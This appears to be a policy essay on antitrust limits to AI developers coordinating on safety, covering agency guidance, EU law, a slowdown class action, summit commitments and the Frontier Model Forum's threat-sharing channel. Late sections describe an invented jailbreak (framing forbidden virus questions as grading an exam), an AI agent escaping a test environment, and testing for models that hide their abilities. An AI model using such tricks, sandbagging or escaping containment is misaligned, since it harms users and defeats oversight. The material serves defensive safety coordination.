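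In April 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said in a joint statement that well-designed sharing of technical cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress went further in 2015 and passed a temporary antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information. The 2014 statement is a useful model for warnings about AI, but as Mondaq explains, it doesn't settle whether developers may coordinate on capabilities, release timing or pace. It also guides only the agencies' own enforcement, so a judge in a private lawsuit may find it persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

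Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a particular plan. They write to the antitrust division before they start, describe the plan, and hand over the relevant documents and details of any oral understandings. The division can ask for more information and make its own enquiries. It may then reply that it does not currently intend to sue, decline to state its intentions, or take some other position. It publishes the request and its reply.

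The reply doesn't bind the courts, the states or private plaintiffs. The division can also change its mind, although it says it has never brought a criminal case against a company that had disclosed everything. The FTC issues advisory opinions that serve a similar purpose. A review can take months, which is a long time in AI development, but the agencies can move faster. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, they aimed to answer urgent requests within seven days of receiving the information they needed.

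More general guidance is missing. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026, according to AI Central. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still working on an update. Even the old guidelines might not have helped much, because their safe zone for joint research generally required at least three comparable research efforts outside the project, and a project that most frontier developers joined might not leave three.

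### Article 101 in the European Union

US developers that sell in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" (coordination that falls short of an agreement) that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that limit or control production, investment or technical development. A pact to slow AI research could therefore fit that description even if research doesn't count as output.

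Article 101 makes an exception for agreements that improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and don't eliminate it. The companies must prove that their agreement meets all of these conditions. A joint testing project might meet them. A general slowdown would be hard to justify, partly because it's difficult to show that it would promote technical progress, though developers could argue that safer AI is progress too. EU rules also automatically exempt much joint research, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%.

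European law is also strict about sharing information. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors can be enough to establish a concerted practice. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because German carmakers had used technical meetings to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The Commission accepted other parts of their cooperation, including a common design for the filler neck of the tank that holds the cleaning fluid, which suggests that companies can share technical standards as long as they don't agree on how good their products will be.

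### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult. He wrote that the US government didn't need to join the companies' talks but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

Andrew Ferguson, the head of the FTC, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from newcomers. Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, argued that existing laws already dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine collaboration on safety needed no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq quotes all three.

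Stanley Woodward, who now runs the antitrust division, was more welcoming. On 17 September he said the government was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, and that any frontier lab with a concern could have a meeting. No lab had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a "broad" exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Both accounts could be true if the companies approached other officials or made their request later.

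Not all the companies thought they needed to wait for an exemption or new legislation. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI could begin work without either, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had already said on 15 September that it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* reported.

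Part of the disagreement comes from people talking about different things. Kanter is probably right that developers can warn each other about threats without an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks the existing options leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But neither point helps developers that want to agree on how fast to develop AI.

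The Justice Department doesn't seem to have issued guidance on AI safety by mid-November. On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts, several of whom were still asking for it. Most of them opposed a formal exemption.

### The class action

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is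 too dangerous", which closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The Indian Express compares the case to carmakers, which can each decide to add a safety feature before launching their next car but can't agree with one another to stop making faster cars for the next few years.

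The claim has at least three weak points:

- *Whether there was an agreement.* Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest a real agreement, and similar behaviour alone isn't enough. Praising an essay is not the same as promising to do what it recommends. The one firm commitment in the essay, to embedded evaluators, doesn't limit output, and Musk even doubted that research would slow. On the other hand, companies can make an agreement in public, and Lehane's remark about weeks of talks gives the plaintiffs something to ask about.
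- *The July statement.* The plaintiffs say that the coordination began in July 2026, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the pressure not to slow down alone. But the statement asked the government to support a global slowdown, and antitrust law generally doesn't punish people for petitioning the government.
- *The harm.* The plaintiffs would have to show how much better the models would have been without the agreement, and what that was worth to a subscriber.

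Later events may strengthen the plaintiffs' case. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, saying it wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. The delay was lawful if Anthropic decided on it alone, but it would be evidence for the plaintiffs if Anthropic delayed because its rivals had promised to hold back too.

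The latest known ruling is procedural and doesn't settle whether there was an agreement or whether it would have been illegal. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused the separation.

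### Whether developers should get an exemption

Legal uncertainty can stop cooperation that a court would eventually have allowed. Felstead says that a company's lawyers have to ask whether it wants to face years of litigation, with the risk of triple damages and follow-on suits, even if they expect to win. Agency guidance offers limited protection because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, and an agency can't create an exemption that Congress hasn't passed. If Amodei wants a waiver that protects companies from suits like the one in California, he needs legislation. The case for legislation is strongest for agreements on the pace of development, which might do the most to reduce racing and have the least legal protection now.

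One objection to an exemption is that it would allow the leading companies to coordinate without requiring them to. They could agree on a slow pace while they were ahead, or on tests that a smaller company couldn't afford, and call both safety measures. One expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. According to The Indian Express, the French AI developer Mistral accused some incumbents of using the moment to push for rules that favour them. An exemption also wouldn't bind a company that refused to sign an agreement, and that may well be the company its rivals worry about most.

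Opponents of an exemption have the better argument on meetings, joint research and staff exchanges, because companies can do most of this within the existing law. Agreements on pace are different, but a law that required every developer to stop at the same thresholds would probably be better than an exemption. Felstead points out that companies that obey such a law aren't conspiring, though he doubts that Congress will act soon. InfoCom reports that Amodei's proposals of 30 November, which go in this direction, asked Congress for binding rules that would let the authorities block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching safeguards.

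If Congress won't go that far, the Defense Production Act is a possible model for something narrower. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate the distribution of medical equipment. This supervision would ease some of the worry about private deals, but the approach would require a government that wanted AI developers to coordinate, and President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown.

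### How to clear a programme

Organisers can avoid most of these problems by taking some care at the start. Mondaq recommends a narrow purpose, limits on sensitive information, independent decisions and a check on whether the programme would exclude anyone.

1. *Define the purpose.* The companies write down the safety problem, why they need each other to solve it, and what information that takes. "Find out whether our tests can detect a model that hides its abilities" is narrow enough. "Coordinate on responsible development" isn't, because it could include almost anything.
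2. *Choose the protection.* Joint research can go to the agencies under the NCRPA within 90 days of signing. For something less familiar, such as common thresholds, the companies can request a business review letter before they begin. They need separate advice on Article 101.
3. *Choose the people.* Safety researchers are a better choice than managers who set prices or release dates. Published criteria for joining, and some way for smaller developers to get the results, make it harder to claim that the programme exists to exclude them.
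4. *Screen the agenda.* Lawyers read the agenda and slides in advance and rewrite or remove risky items. "When will your next model finish testing?" could become "Which parts of this test take the longest?"
5. *Have counsel present.* A lawyer attends with the authority to stop the discussion. If someone mentions a release date, the others should object at once and leave if it continues, because a court may take silence as acceptance.
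6. *Keep records.* The minutes should show what each company shared, who received it and why they needed it. Plaintiffs may eventually get to read them, so they have to be accurate. Staff on exchange need similar rules, since they will hear things that were never on an agenda.
7. *Leave decisions independent.* Each company decides alone what to do with the results, and writes down its own reasons. It doesn't promise its rivals to delay a release, and they don't penalize it if it goes ahead.

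Ruling out promises and penalties between rivals makes their cooperation less stable. Companies can still publish their own safety policies, let evaluators check them and respond to what their rivals do. But courts are more suspicious of a decision that would make business sense only if rivals did the same. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. That position is sensible in a race, but a plaintiff could call it an invitation to collude.

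## Holding regular meetings

Once lawyers have approved a programme, its organisers must decide who should meet, how often, and what they should produce. Rival AI developers already meet in three settings, which differ a lot in how much one company can learn about another.

| | Public summit | Closed workshop | Standing working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who attends** | Ministers, chief executives, heads of policy | Invited specialists from companies, universities and government | Safety and security staff whom each company assigns |
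| **How often** | Every six to twelve months | Often only once on a given subject | Every few weeks or months |
| **What it produces** | Declarations and public promises | A note of the discussion | Definitions, test methods, technical reports |
| **What a rival can learn** | What a company will promise in public | What its experts worry about | Whether its staff are competent and do what they said they would |

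Summits get the most attention, but a careless company can make the same speech there as a careful one. Closed workshops allow more candour. The Ditchley Foundation hosted one on AI, chaired by Sir Nigel Shadbolt, for computer scientists, business leaders, politicians, journalists and a pastor, and published a note that gives their views without names. The 2023 workshop on confidence-building measures was similar. But the people at a workshop may never meet again, so they may not find out whether the others acted on what they said.

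Working groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum's groups on biology and cyber operations, bring the same staff together repeatedly. If a tester from company B says in January that her team will close a gap in its tests, a tester from company A can ask her about it in March. This chance to follow up makes working groups the most promising setting for building trust, though outsiders know least about them.

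### Bletchley, Seoul and a promise with a deadline

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) that AI should be safe and human-centric, but the declaration didn't commit any company to anything. The more lasting result was the series of summits that it began. According to the UK government's record of the discussions, a single summit couldn't resolve the challenges. Countries also agreed to support a scientific report on AI risks under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

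At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Outsiders could check whether they had done so. According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain what the company would do if it reached them. If a company couldn't keep a risk below its threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that Bengio welcomed the commitments but thought regulation would have to back them up. Four more companies joined later.

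The deadline seems to have prompted most of the large developers to publish their frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. By March, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven published frameworks, including a draft from xAI. By December, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed only one more, for a total of twelve.

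That leaves eight of the twenty signatories without a framework, including all three Chinese ones, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. SaferAI, a research organisation, names only six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are probably IBM and Samsung, which signed in Seoul but are not among SaferAI's six or METR's twelve.

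### What the frameworks contain

A company could technically keep the promise by publishing almost anything. Soon after the deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen companies had failed to keep some part of the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

METR checked which elements each of the twelve frameworks contained. Nine have thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42 have all three. By this count, six of the twenty signatories have written down the central parts of what they promised.

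SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), is more demanding. It scored each of the twelve from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

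Anthropic was highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, G42 at 24, Meta at 21 and Google DeepMind at 20. Microsoft and Amazon were each at 18, xAI and Nvidia each at 16, Magic at 11, Naver at 10 and Cohere at 8. The median was 18 percent.

These low scores are measured against a standard from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. They judged documents, so a company with good practices and a thin document would score badly, while a company that didn't follow its own document could score well. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share test results. The scores also date from before Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third.

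A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest on governance, where the best provisions together would earn 75 percent and the median company scores 20 percent. Companies could close this gap without inventing anything or revealing product plans, so comparing these provisions would be an easy first task for a working group.

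The study also shows why the frameworks currently do little for trust. If a company writes that it will pause "as appropriate", its rivals can't tell whether it has broken its word. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to what competitors have already released. If a competitor lowers its standards, these companies may then do the same without breaking any promise.

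### Do companies that meet keep their promises?

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published a framework, as did six of the other fourteen signatories. The members scored an average of 24 percent in SaferAI's study, compared with 14 percent for the non-members that published one.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on a different set of promises, which they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, and found the same pattern. The forum's six members had the six highest scores, all at least 66 percent. The forum's meetings may have contributed, since it has published technical reports partly to help companies meet their commitments.

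But companies that qualify for the forum can also afford larger safety and policy teams. Earlier signatories of the White House promises also generally scored higher, and the study suggests this may be because their business practices already fitted the promises better. The forum's six members are all among the first seven companies to sign, so these scores can't separate the effect of membership from that of signing early. A fairer test would compare the same companies before and after they joined, but Amazon and Meta joined in the same month as the Seoul summit, which makes even that comparison hard to interpret.

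### How the summits changed

Each host government chose its own subject. The Bletchley meeting was an AI Safety Summit. France used the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 to attract investment, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. India wanted to talk about development at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Companies there promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages.

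These are reasonable subjects for a summit, but the changes left no one responsible for following up on the Seoul promises. Companies were due to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, but outside groups, mainly METR, SaferAI and the Midas Project, kept track of which ones had. A company that had ignored its promise could attend the next summit and discuss other subjects.

Two leading Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, hadn't signed the Seoul commitments, according to Stelling and colleagues. If a company worries mainly about a rival that doesn't attend the meetings, the companies that do attend can't reassure it.

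### The Dumfries House meetings

On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei called for a slowdown, King Charles III brought AI executives together at Dumfries House in Scotland. He had invited about 30 AI leaders, according to *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026). They included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and OpenAI's chief financial officer Sarah Friar. Buckingham Palace confirmed that China was represented but gave no details, according to *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (NDTV Profit, 2026).

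The King opened the meeting but took no part in the talks. The Ditchley Foundation ran them and had reportedly prepared a draft charter beforehand, according to Le360's *En Écosse, Charles III réunit les poids lourds de l’IA* (2026). The participants didn't all agree. According to The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026), Huang argued that each company should hold back its own unsafe products, and he had criticised the call for a general slowdown.

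Confidential discussions followed over the autumn, and on 4 December the foundation published ten Dumfries House Principles at a reception in Buckingham Palace. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says they aren't meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) lists all ten. They describe AI as an engine of human progress and prudence at the frontier as common sense. Under them, AI should serve people and the environment, power over it should be accountable, and humans should stay responsible when the stakes are highest. The principles apply in both the physical and digital worlds. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and its benefits and burdens should be fairly shared. The last two principles concern decent work and education. One passage adds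 that absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems will need international agreement.

Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) reports that no company has formally signed and that none has to report on what it does about any of this. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the companies "signatories", citing the BBC. But the foundation's own announcement mentions only participants from the companies, which fits Freedom Bunker's account better.

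The Dumfries House Principles don't assign anyone a task, whereas the Seoul commitments called for each company to produce a document by a certain date. Principles without tasks are an old problem. In 2017, AI researchers and others agreed at Asilomar in California on a principle of "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among developers. *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration* (Conn, 2017) quotes John Havens, who ran an ethics project at the engineering association IEEE. He loved the sentiment but wanted another sentence after it: "Give me a next step to make that happen."

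The companies also changed who they sent. OpenAI sent Friar in September and George Osborne, who handles its relations with governments, in December. Anthropic sent its head of global affairs and then a regional policy leader, according to The National. Huang did not attend in December. Of the executives the press named, only Hassabis seems to have attended both events, and he had stopped running Google's AI work in August. The King said he hoped the relationships people had built while drafting the principles would help put the principles into practice. That may still happen among the people who drafted them, but the two receptions can't have helped much.

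Britain may turn the principles into a firmer agreement. WSOC-TV reported in *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate a global AI agreement for leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027. The outcome would again depend on what a host government wanted.

### Does talking make people cooperate?

Since the 1950s, researchers have run experiments in which people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, or similar games, for money. The researchers let only some players talk before they choose. If players cared only about the money, talking shouldn't affect their choices in a single round, because nobody has to do what they said they would.

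Discussion greatly increases cooperation in experiments on social dilemmas. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) pooled experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that discussion raised the rate of cooperation by more than 45 percentage points in single-round games and by about 40 in repeated ones. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 results and found that, overall, average cooperation was 1.01 standard deviations higher in groups that could communicate than in groups that couldn't (*d* = 1.01), which is a large effect for an experiment on human behavior.

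How people communicated made a big difference. For face-to-face discussion *d* was 1.21, and for written messages it was 0.46. If we assume normal distributions, a randomly chosen player who had talked face to face has about an 80 percent chance of being more cooperative than one who hadn't communicated. For written messages the chance is about 63 percent, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

Two of Balliet's other results are encouraging for AI developers. Talking helped more in larger groups. In repeated games, it made no significant difference whether people talked before or during the game, so companies that are already racing may still benefit from talking.

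Talking also compares well with incentives. *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, a separate meta-analysis, found a *d* of 0.51 for rewards and 0.70 for punishments. The experiments differed, so this doesn't prove that talking is better. But *Institutions and cooperation*, which covers six decades of research and nine features of such games, finds that communication and sanctions raise cooperation the most.

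Talking might increase cooperation because people come to like each other, because they make promises they don't want to break, or because they find out whom they are dealing with. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) designed an experiment to separate these explanations. Face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and they attributed about 41 of those points (74 percent) to players judging how cooperative their opponent was and acting accordingly. This is close to what regular meetings would need to achieve, since it concerns what one developer believes another will do rather than how much they like each other.

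A company is much harder to judge than a person. In the experiments, the person who talks also makes the choice, usually a few minutes later. If B's head of policy convinces A's that she is sincere, A has learned something about her, but she may not know how many weeks of testing B will do next spring, and she probably can't decide it. She may also persuade people for a living. Players in the experiments can promise whatever they like, but a company's lawyers will stop it from promising its rivals to slow down.

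It would therefore be wrong to expect an effect of anything like 56 points from a meeting of AI developers. The advantage of face-to-face talk over written messages is more likely to apply to such a meeting than the size of the effect is, because that advantage depends less on who makes the final decision.

### What happened when real competitors met

*From the Bottom Up?* (Rosenkopf, Metiu and George, 2001) studied cellular phone companies, whose engineers and middle managers sat together on technical standards committees. The more committees two companies shared, the more likely they were to form an alliance later. This link was weaker for companies that already had alliances with each other.

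This supports the idea that technical staff can build relationships that their employers later use. But companies that were already considering an alliance may have chosen the same committees, so the committees may not have caused the whole effect. An alliance also makes money for both partners, while extra safety testing mostly costs money. Frontier developers already have many ties. For example, Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. Committees might therefore add less between those companies than between companies without such ties.

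The Sugar Institute is a closer match in one respect, since its members were rivals who each did better by cheating. The institute, a trade association of American sugar refiners, operated from the late 1920s until the courts stopped its main practices in the 1930s. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) draws on detailed notes of the institute's weekly meetings. The refiners standardised their business practices, which made secret price cuts easier to detect. They didn't agree on a price or on how much to produce.

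Refiners used the meetings to interpret the rules, adapt them to new situations, explain in advance actions that others might mistake for cheating, and work out whether somebody had cheated. Some did cheat, but the others retaliated much less harshly than the grim trigger would require, and the arrangement survived.

AI developers could use meetings for the same purposes. If B drops a test because a better one has replaced it, B can explain this before A hears a rumour and draws the wrong conclusion. Shared definitions of tests would make departures easier to notice, as standard sales terms did for the refiners.

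The refiners differed from AI developers in two important ways. First, a refiner could learn about a secret discount from customers, who had every reason to mention it. An AI company's customers don't know which tests it skipped, so meetings between AI developers need some other source of facts. Second, the refiners were breaking the law at their customers' expense. The study shows that frequent meetings can sustain an agreement, whether or not it is good for anyone else.

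### Choices for the organiser

*Frequency.* If breaches come to light only at meetings, one could go undetected for the whole time between two meetings. In the earlier example of a race that might end in any year, cooperation survives only if a breach is detected within about sixteen months, so annual meetings would leave little margin for a missed meeting. The refiners met weekly to discuss prices, but safety teams may have nothing new to report after a week. Quarterly meetings with short calls in between seem a sensible start.

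The cellular study supports sending engineers, who know what their company tests. The experiments suggest that people should meet whoever makes the decision, and executives decide whether test results delay a release. An organiser can include both by having the engineers meet every quarter and the executives responsible for safety join them once a year. Heads of policy can also attend, but shouldn't replace either group.

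People rarely admit that their tests failed if a journalist may quote them. The usual solution, as at Ditchley, is to let participants use what they hear without revealing who said it. But competition lawyers want accurate minutes of who shared what, and outsiders may suspect a cartel if nothing is published. The organiser can keep full minutes under a lawyer's control and publish the agenda, the list of companies and a summary that doesn't name speakers.

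The chair of the meetings shouldn't work for or depend on funding from any of the competing developers. A university or a charity is a better choice than the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies attending. The King could bring rivals together partly because he had nothing to sell. But a working group also needs a chair who understands the tests well enough to notice a vague answer.

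Each meeting should produce a written list of tasks, with a person responsible and a date for each, and the next meeting should begin with that list. Setting a deadline at Seoul led companies to publish eleven frameworks by roughly the due date, while two years of summit declarations produced few results that anyone could count.

Having the same people attend matters as much as any of these. If each company names two engineers and a deputy, and sends at least one of them every time, somebody will remember what the company said last time. Companies that don't attend are harder to deal with, because the organiser can publish the entry criteria and send them the technical results but can't make them come.

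### A year of quarterly meetings

In this invented example, six developers want to find out whether their tests can detect a model that hides its abilities. Each sends two testers and a lawyer to a meeting chaired by a university professor. Lawyers have screened the agenda in advance.

| Meeting | Agenda | Output |
|---|---|---|
| **January** | Each company explains how it tests for hidden abilities. The group agrees on what counts as "hiding". | A two-page definition, and one task for each company, with a name and a date |
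| **April** | The professor's lab has trained a small public model to conceal how well it plays chess. Each team has had two weeks to find out what it conceals, and they compare methods. | A table of which methods worked and which failed |
| **July** | Each company describes one case where its tests missed something in a model that is already on sale. | A list of weaknesses, and a fix that each company chooses for itself |
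| **October** | Safety executives join. The chair goes through every task since January. Outside experts comment on the results. | A public summary, and a decision on whether to continue |

The chair sends out the list of tasks two weeks after each meeting, and a half-hour call six weeks later covers any that have run into difficulty. If each meeting takes two days of each attendee's time, including preparation, the six companies together use 144 working days a year, which is less than one full-time employee works in a year.

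Whether B finishes its tasks should affect A's trust more than whether it attends the meetings. Suppose a careful company finishes a task on time 90 percent of the time and a careless one 60 percent, because the careless one keeps moving its testers to the next release. If A starts with trust of 0.5, one task finished on time raises it to 0.6, two to 0.69 and four to 0.84. If B finishes three and misses one, A's trust ends up at 0.46, slightly below where it began. With the attendance numbers used earlier, attending all four meetings would raise it only to 0.55.

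These figures overstate the evidence because they count each task separately, when a company that wants a good reputation can assign one reliable person to do all four. The April exercise is harder to fake because a weak team won't find the hidden ability, even if it finishes on time. A company could still do well in all four meetings and then skip the same tests on its own next model. Its rivals would notice only if they heard about problems as they happened or tested the model themselves.

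## Sharing warnings about threats and incidents

Quarterly meetings are too slow for some news. If company B discovers in February that a simple trick defeats its model's safeguards, company A shouldn't have to wait until April to find out. Since March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum has run a private channel where members can warn each other as problems arise.

### What the members agreed

All six members signed the agreement behind the channel. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the forum spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on what it should cover and what legal protection they needed. Sharing is voluntary, and the information has to fall into one of three categories:

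- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid, and data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from.
- *Threats* are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. A warning might describe the attackers, their methods or the traces they leave.
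- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

Only members may receive the information, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards, designing safety tests and creating training data to close a known gap. So a member that learns of a weakness in a competitor's model can check its own model for the same weakness but can't mention it to the competitor's customers. The forum also built legal and technical systems to keep the exchanges confidential and within competition law, though it has published few details of how they work.

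The scope is deliberately narrow. It leaves out more ordinary problems with AI and everyone who isn't a member, including governments, universities and smaller developers. It also has no obvious place for a developer's own lapses, such as B dropping a set of tests or forgetting to disconnect a test environment from the internet, because these are neither attacks on a model nor dangerous abilities. A can therefore use the channel to learn about a hole in B's safeguards, but not to learn that B has stopped looking for holes, which would matter more for A's trust in B.

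### Sharing, reporting and responding

The forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Suppose an AI agent gets out of B's test environment and into another company's network. In incident response, B's engineers cut the connection, repair the damage and perhaps call in outside investigators. Incident reporting is the formal notice B sends to a public authority if a law requires it. Information sharing means telling other developers how the agent got out, so that they can check their own test environments.

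Information sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, while reports usually go from a company to an authority after an event that meets a set definition. Reporting can also be voluntary, as in the system for AI safety incidents that a bill from Senator Mark Warner would create (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The forum stays out of mandatory reporting, according to slides it prepared for a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute (NIST, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026).

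Confusing voluntary warnings with mandatory reports can do harm, because a company that had to notify a regulator every time it warned a rival would warn its rivals less often. The forum therefore wants companies to share near misses and other early signs of trouble voluntarily, and to be required to report only events above a clear threshold. There is a good case for this, but the forum's members would have to file the reports, so they also have their own reasons to want fewer of them.

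### One warning, from discovery to fix

This example is invented, because the forum hasn't published an account of a real warning.

1. *Discovery.* On a Monday, a tester at B finds that the company's chat model will answer forbidden questions about computer viruses if she first asks it to grade an imaginary exam. The trick works in 40 of 100 attempts.
2. *First fix.* B's engineers add a temporary filter. They also find that the trick works on older models, so it probably doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the new one.
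3. *Clearance.* On Tuesday a lawyer confirms that the trick counts as a vulnerability. He removes the name of an unreleased model on which the tester had also tried it.
4. *Warning.* On Wednesday B sends the other five members a description of the trick, the 100 prompts, its own results and the design of the filter.
5. *Rivals' tests.* A's safeguards team runs the prompts on its own model, and 25 of them work. At company C only two do, because an existing filter catches the rest.
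6. *Rivals' fixes.* A copies B's filter, which brings the number down to ten. The following week it trains its model on similar examples, and the number falls to one. C decides that its existing filter needs only a small change.
7. *Reply.* A tells B that the filter fails when the exam is in French. B finds the same hole in its own version and closes it.

The warning is useful because it includes the prompts. If B had written only that members should look out for role-playing attacks, A would have had nothing to test. B also benefits, because A found a weakness that B had missed.

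The warning makes A's model safer whether or not B is careful, but it should raise A's trust in B only a little. The trick worked on several companies' models, so B lost little by reporting it. If 60 percent of careful companies would send such a warning and 45 percent of careless ones would, A's trust would rise from 0.5 to 0.57. In the earlier example, volunteering a damaging incident raised it to 0.8.

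### What the members have exchanged

Before the agreement, the forum had tried the idea with material members were publishing anyway. It arranged for researchers at the other companies to hear about several jailbreaks Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported on the first year of its information-sharing agreement in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions that either a student or an attacker might ask, such as one about a virus. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the forum, starting with other frontier developers. In May it added that the exchanges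 had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

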